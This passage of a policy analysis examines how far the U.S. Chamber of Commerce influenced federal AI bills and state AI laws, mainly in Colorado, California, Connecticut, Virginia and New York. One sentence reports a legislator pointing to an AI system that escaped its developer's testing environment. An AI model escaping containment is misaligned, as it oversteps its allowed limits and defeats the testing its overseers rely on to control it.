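The order served the Chamber's goal by different means. In its October comments on state laws, the Chamber had asked for preemption, not lawsuits against states or cuts to their broadband funds. The funding condition looks more like Cruz's June proposal. The Chamber may have suggested these measures in private, but its written comments are not evidence that it did.

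In the same submission, the Chamber made narrower requests. It asked for a legal safe harbor for lenders that cannot easily explain why their AI models turned down a borrower, and for faster security approval when a company adds AI features to software the government already uses. Few people outside the affected industries follow such questions, so if an agency adopted one of these proposals in much the form the Chamber suggested, that would be better evidence of influence than another speech against a patchwork.

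The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026 was closer to the Chamber's main request. It recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome national standard". In a Chamber statement, Bradley applauded the White House's vision of a single framework (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

Other groups had asked for much the same. In January, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from several organizations, had asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, quoted its own earlier call for a federal framework to replace the state patchwork and added, "The White House has now said the same thing." The Foundation's claim is about as strong as any the Chamber could make from the same evidence,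 although the Chamber is vastly larger. The White House framework was also only a recommendation, which would need Congress to turn it into law.

### The bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements. In return, it would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years.

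Roll Call described a document from Trahan's office that listed some of the state laws the bill would have affected. The bill would have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. It would have "federalized" the laws on advanced AI models in California, New York and Illinois, but state attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards.

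The Chamber does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft. It had reasons to be lukewarm, because the draft would not have preempted state laws on how companies use AI. Those laws, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, affect most of the Chamber's members and are the ones it complains about most. The draft's preemption would mainly have helped companies that build AI models.

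The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, and would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on these subjects.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors said the bill would prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. The Chamber often uses that word, but so do the White House and other trade groups, so it is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill. Erin Houchin, a Republican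 sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. They did not credit the Chamber with any part in the bill, though few sponsors would publicly thank a business lobby. The Chamber does not appear to have announced a position on the bill.

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a new version with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. The full text was still unreleased on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). No Chamber response has surfaced, but the change conflicts with what the Chamber has asked for since 2025.

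The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, has also not yet persuaded Congress to pass preemption. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which probably makes full preemption less likely.

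### Has lobbying throttled federal regulation?

Some critics go further and say that business lobbying has effectively stifled federal AI regulation. Congress has passed no broad AI law, and the Chamber is the largest single lobbying force in the field by most measures. But good evidence also supports at least two other explanations for what happened in 2025 and 2026.

The White House opposed heavy AI regulation before the Chamber submitted its advice. In January 2025, Trump withdrew President Biden's main AI order and signed one on removing barriers to AI. The next month, Vice President Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The Chamber quoted Vance's speech approvingly in its March submission, so on this point it was following the administration, at least in public. Trump's June 2026 order on federal reviews of the most advanced new models made the reviews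 voluntary. The Chamber may still have had a longer-term influence on how Republican officials think about AI, since it published its first AI principles in 2019.

Congress is also divided over preemption. The Great American AI Act had three sponsors from each party, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates also objected. Lobbying may have slowed regulation indirectly here. If business groups insist on preemption as a condition of federal safety rules, they make those rules harder to pass, because many Democrats will not accept it. That is a reasonable suspicion about the industry as a whole, but there is no direct evidence that the Chamber's lobbying led Obernolte and Trahan to combine preemption with safety rules.

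The strongest evidence that the Chamber has blocked federal AI legislation would be a bill that had enough votes and died after the Chamber opposed it. In its best-documented federal fight, however, the Chamber wanted Congress to pass the moratorium, and the Senate refused. Blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one, but much harder for outsiders to detect. A lobbyist who privately persuades a committee chair not to schedule a vote may leave no public record.

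## Has the Chamber changed state AI laws?

State vetoes are better evidence of influence than federal bills that fail without explanation. The Chamber publishes letters asking governors for vetoes, and governors usually explain their decisions, so outsiders can compare the Chamber's arguments with the governor's reasons. The most useful case is Colorado, whose governor signed an AI law in 2024 over the Chamber's objections. Two years later, the state replaced it with a much weaker one.

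### What Colorado required in 2024

SB 24-205 was the first comprehensive state AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning tools that make, or are a substantial factor in, consequential decisions about people, such as those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care.

*Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, lists the main duties. Companies had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, where software unlawfully disadvantages people because of traits such as race or sex. They also had to run a risk-management program, assess the impact of high-risk uses every year, give people detailed notices, and tell the attorney general about known or foreseeable discrimination.

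These duties aimed to prevent harm. An employer, for example, would have had to look for discrimination before any rejected applicant complained of it.

On May 7, 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, to veto the bill. It argued that legislators had rushed the bill without studying the gaps in existing law, and that new rules should fill only those gaps and match the level of risk. It also warned that the bill could stop small businesses from using AI and would add to the patchwork of state laws. The Chamber did not object to any particular duty in the bill. Chamber of Progress (2024), a separate technology trade group, asked for a veto three days later and criticized the bill's "extensive disclosure requirements".

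The Chamber lost when Polis signed the bill, but he said he was worried about its effect on the technology industry and objected that it departed from usual practice by "regulating the results of AI system usage, regardless of intent". In a Chamber article that June, Richards (2024) wrote that the signing statement "sounded more like a veto" and urged other states to heed it. The Chamber's letter had not raised the point about intent, which suggests that Polis had doubts of his own.

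### How the state replaced the law

Polis and other leaders began calling for changes as soon as the bill became law. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. Legislators could agree only to delay the law until June 30, 2026.

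Polis set up a working group in October 2025, and it published a draft bill in March 2026. The next month Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that reducing bias would require developers to take race and sex into account, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement, and a federal judge temporarily stayed it, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revisions to Landmark AI Regulations* (2026).

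Legislators then passed the working group's draft, with small changes, as SB 26-189. Polis signed it on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper. The new law removes many of the provisions that xAI challenged, so it may make some or all of the lawsuit moot. However, the plaintiffs had indicated they might challenge the new version too.

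The table compares the two laws, based on the accounts by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, DLA Piper and EPIC.

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in them | Those that "materially influence" such decisions, with exemptions for low-stakes uses, advertising and fraud prevention |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
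| Risk-management program | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessments | Required every year | Not required |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required for known or foreseeable discrimination | Not required |
| Notices | Detailed notices before and after a decision | Notice before use, and an explanation after an adverse decision |
| Challenging a decision | Right to appeal | Right to review by a person, set out in more detail |
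| Liability | Any company at fault could owe the full amount | Each company pays according to its fault |
| Time to fix a violation | None | 60 days, until 2030 |

The new law drops nearly all the preventive duties. A person turned down for a loan can still learn that software played a part, correct wrong information and, in some cases, ask a human to review the decision. But the lender no longer has to test the software for bias beforehand.

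### Did the new law meet the Chamber's objections?

The Chamber's argument that existing laws already covered many uses of AI is the one that SB 26-189 matches most closely, since it leaves discrimination to those laws.

The new law does less for small businesses. The 2024 law had already exempted many companies with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk-management program and the annual assessments, so dropping those duties mainly helps larger firms. Small firms get a chance to fix mistakes, but they still have to give notices and keep compliance records for three years. A small firm that buys its software will not have to pay for the developer's share of the fault, but the developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to by contract. If the firm uses the tool in some other way, it may have to bear the cost alone.

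The Chamber had also asked for a thorough review before Colorado acted. The working group provided one, although its meetings were not fully open to the public. But the legislature again moved fast, and a Senate committee approved the bill four days after it was introduced.

The Chamber has had little success in reducing the patchwork of state AI laws. Colorado still has its own AI law, and DLA Piper points out that it differs from California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect the same day as Colorado's law. California's rules cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, while Colorado's law covers anything that "materially influences" the decision. An employer in both states will have to apply both tests.

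Overall, the new law is much closer to what the Chamber wanted, but this is weak evidence that the Chamber caused the change. Its 2024 objections were so general that almost any narrower law would have met most of them.

### Who deserves the credit?

Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent to influence AI policy. He told a committee that the money could have built a new wing on the Capitol, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). Rodriguez was well placed to see the lobbying, and his only obvious reason to exaggerate its effect is that losing to money is less embarrassing than losing an argument. His other explanation was that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction" on AI.

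The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had the clearest role of any business group. Polis convened the working group on its recommendation, and its president, Loren Furman, was a member. The U.S. Chamber may have advised the Colorado Chamber or lobbied Polis privately. However, Colorado Newsline and PYMNTS quote people from several sides of the negotiations, and none mentions the U.S. Chamber.

The working group included Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative as well as business representatives. He testified that "tradeoffs and concessions were made on all sides". Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, said his coalition was "cautiously optimistic" about the bill. Their support suggests that business did not dictate the text. They may still have preferred the old law, and supported the new one because the old one might never have taken effect.

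Rodriguez also won a change that businesses disliked. The working group's draft gave companies up to 90 days to fix violations, and this provision had no end date. He called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The final law allows 60 days, and the provision ends in 2030.

The timing helps sort out the other causes. The draft came out before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain its contents, though the suit probably made legislators more willing to pass it. The threat of federal action could have shaped the draft, because President Trump had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Polis had also wanted a narrower law since 2024. He supported the moratorium on state AI laws proposed in Congress, as the Chamber did, while his own attorney general opposed it.

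The U.S. Chamber's best claim to influence in Colorado is therefore indirect. For two years it cited SB 24-205 as a warning to Congress and other states, which may have helped make the law a White House target. But the law was prominent enough that federal officials had little need for the Chamber to point it out.

### The Chamber's requests in other states

The Chamber has publicly asked officials in at least four states, including Colorado, to stop AI bills. The table covers five such bills.

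| Bill | The Chamber's request | What happened | Who else lobbied | The governor's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | House should not take it up | Passed the Senate, died in the House | Connecticut businesses raised concerns | No state should act alone |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Veto | Polis signed it; the state replaced it in 2026 | Chamber of Progress, against | Signing would further a national conversation |
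| California SB 1047 (2024) | Veto | Governor Newsom vetoed it | Google, Meta, OpenAI and the California Chamber, against | It regulated models by size, whatever their use |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Veto | Governor Youngkin vetoed it | ALEC Action, against | It would burden businesses, especially small ones, and cost jobs |
| Colorado HB 26-1210 (2026) | Veto | Polis vetoed it | Business and technology groups, against; EPIC, for | It was too broad and could restrict discounts |

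On April 30, 2024, the Chamber asked the speaker of the Connecticut House for more time to study a bill similar to Colorado's (*U S Chamber Letter to Speaker Ritter on SB 2*, 2024). Governor Ned Lamont's threat to veto the bill seems to have mattered more. He wanted to work with other governors and said "you shouldn't have one state doing it", according to Fortune (2024). Lamont only partly shared the Chamber's view, because he was open to joint action by the states if Washington failed to lead.

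The fate of the 2025 bill makes the U.S. Chamber look less important. A new version of SB 2 passed the Senate that year, and Lamont's veto threat stopped it again. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), a committee's summary of the testimony, lists Chamber of Progress and the state's bankers among the opponents, but not the U.S. Chamber. If Lamont was willing to block the second bill without a visible push from the U.S. Chamber, he might well have blocked the first without one too.

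California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test, and be able to completely shut down, AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In its August 22 letter, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber argued that the bill would duplicate federal work and discourage open-source AI, which small firms could use to compete with larger ones.

The Chamber joined a large campaign late. The California Chamber was already leading a business coalition against the bill two weeks earlier, according to its own news service (CalChamber, 2024). More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Governor Gavin Newsom had also warned by early June that California could put itself in "a perilous position"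 if it over-regulated. In his veto message, he said California might have to act alone if Congress did not, which is close to the opposite of what the Chamber wanted.

Virginia's HB 2094 resembled Colorado's 2024 law. Jordan Crenshaw's letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) was more specific than the one to Polis. He argued that the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act and, unlike the state's privacy law, gave small businesses no explicit relief. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it because it would place "onerous burdens on our Commonwealth's many business owners", as CIO Dive reported. He also said it would most burden smaller firms and startups without large legal departments. This matches the Chamber's point about small business, but business groups in Connecticut made the same argument about a similar bill that winter. ALEC Action (2025), a conservative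 group that also opposed the bill, urged Youngkin to "continue" his administration's approach to regulation, so it evidently thought he was already inclined to agree.

### Colorado's bill on automated pricing and wages

The Chamber's arguments also closely match the governor's reasons on Colorado's HB 26-1210, which would have barred companies from using personal data to set individual prices or wages. For example, a shop could not have charged a customer more because her online behavior suggested she would pay it, and a ride-hailing company could not have used personal data to pay two drivers differently.

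In a May 11 letter, Richards (2026) argued that the bill defined "surveillance data" too broadly and could end discounts and loyalty rewards that customers like. He also objected that it would let individuals sue. Polis vetoed the bill on June 2, saying it was too broad and could restrict legitimate discounts, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* (2026).

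The governor's explanation included two of the Chamber's three main objections. This is weak evidence of the Chamber's influence because it was not alone in making them. Business and technology groups opposed the bill "en masse", according to a Denver Post story in the Miami Herald. It was also Polis's second veto in a year of a bill on price-setting algorithms, Klamann reported in *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes 'surveillance pricing' bill prioritized by legislative Democrats*. The Chamber may have strengthened his case, but he probably did not need much persuading.

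EPIC, which had testified for the bill, disputed the governor's reason in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026), saying that the bill exempted a long list of discounts. If EPIC is right, Polis accepted a weak argument that the Chamber and others had made. That would be a sign of business influence, though not of the Chamber's in particular.

### Why counting wins misleads

The Chamber got the outcome it asked for on four of the five bills and later got much of what it wanted on the fifth, but this record overstates its influence.

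Lobbyists have the most reason to ask for a veto when they think the governor might agree. Newsom, Lamont and Polis were all friendly to the technology industry and had doubts about AI regulation. A high success rate with such governors may mainly show that the Chamber chooses receptive governors to lobby. It also has many bills to choose from, since Richards counted more than 500 AI bills in state legislatures in 2024 alone.

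The count leaves out laws that passed without any public position from the Chamber. In May 2026 Lamont signed Connecticut's SB 5, whose subjects include companion chatbots, automated hiring decisions and whistleblowers at AI developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) on the bill does not list the U.S. Chamber. Stopping SB 2 in 2024 therefore delayed AI regulation in Connecticut and probably narrowed it, but did not prevent it.

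Counting vetoes also leaves out laws that industry weakened before they took effect. California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, originally required independent audits of large AI developers. Legislators removed the audit requirement shortly before passing the bill in September 2025, and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

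In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators amend it. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that the amendment copied large parts of SB 53. The amendment cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing potentially unsafe models. Hochul described the changes as "certain clarifications" in her signing memo, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

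The U.S. Chamber does not appear to have taken a public position on either bill, and the visible pressure came from others. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Chamber of Progress as opposed and the California Chamber as opposed unless it was amended. In New York, the campaign against the RAISE Act included Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, said he "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community".

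Technology companies and investors got large concessions on these two state laws without any visible help from the Chamber, so they might also have got the vetoes in California and Colorado, the Chamber's apparent wins, without it. The Chamber still benefited, since it could later cite the RAISE Act to argue against New York City's AI bills.
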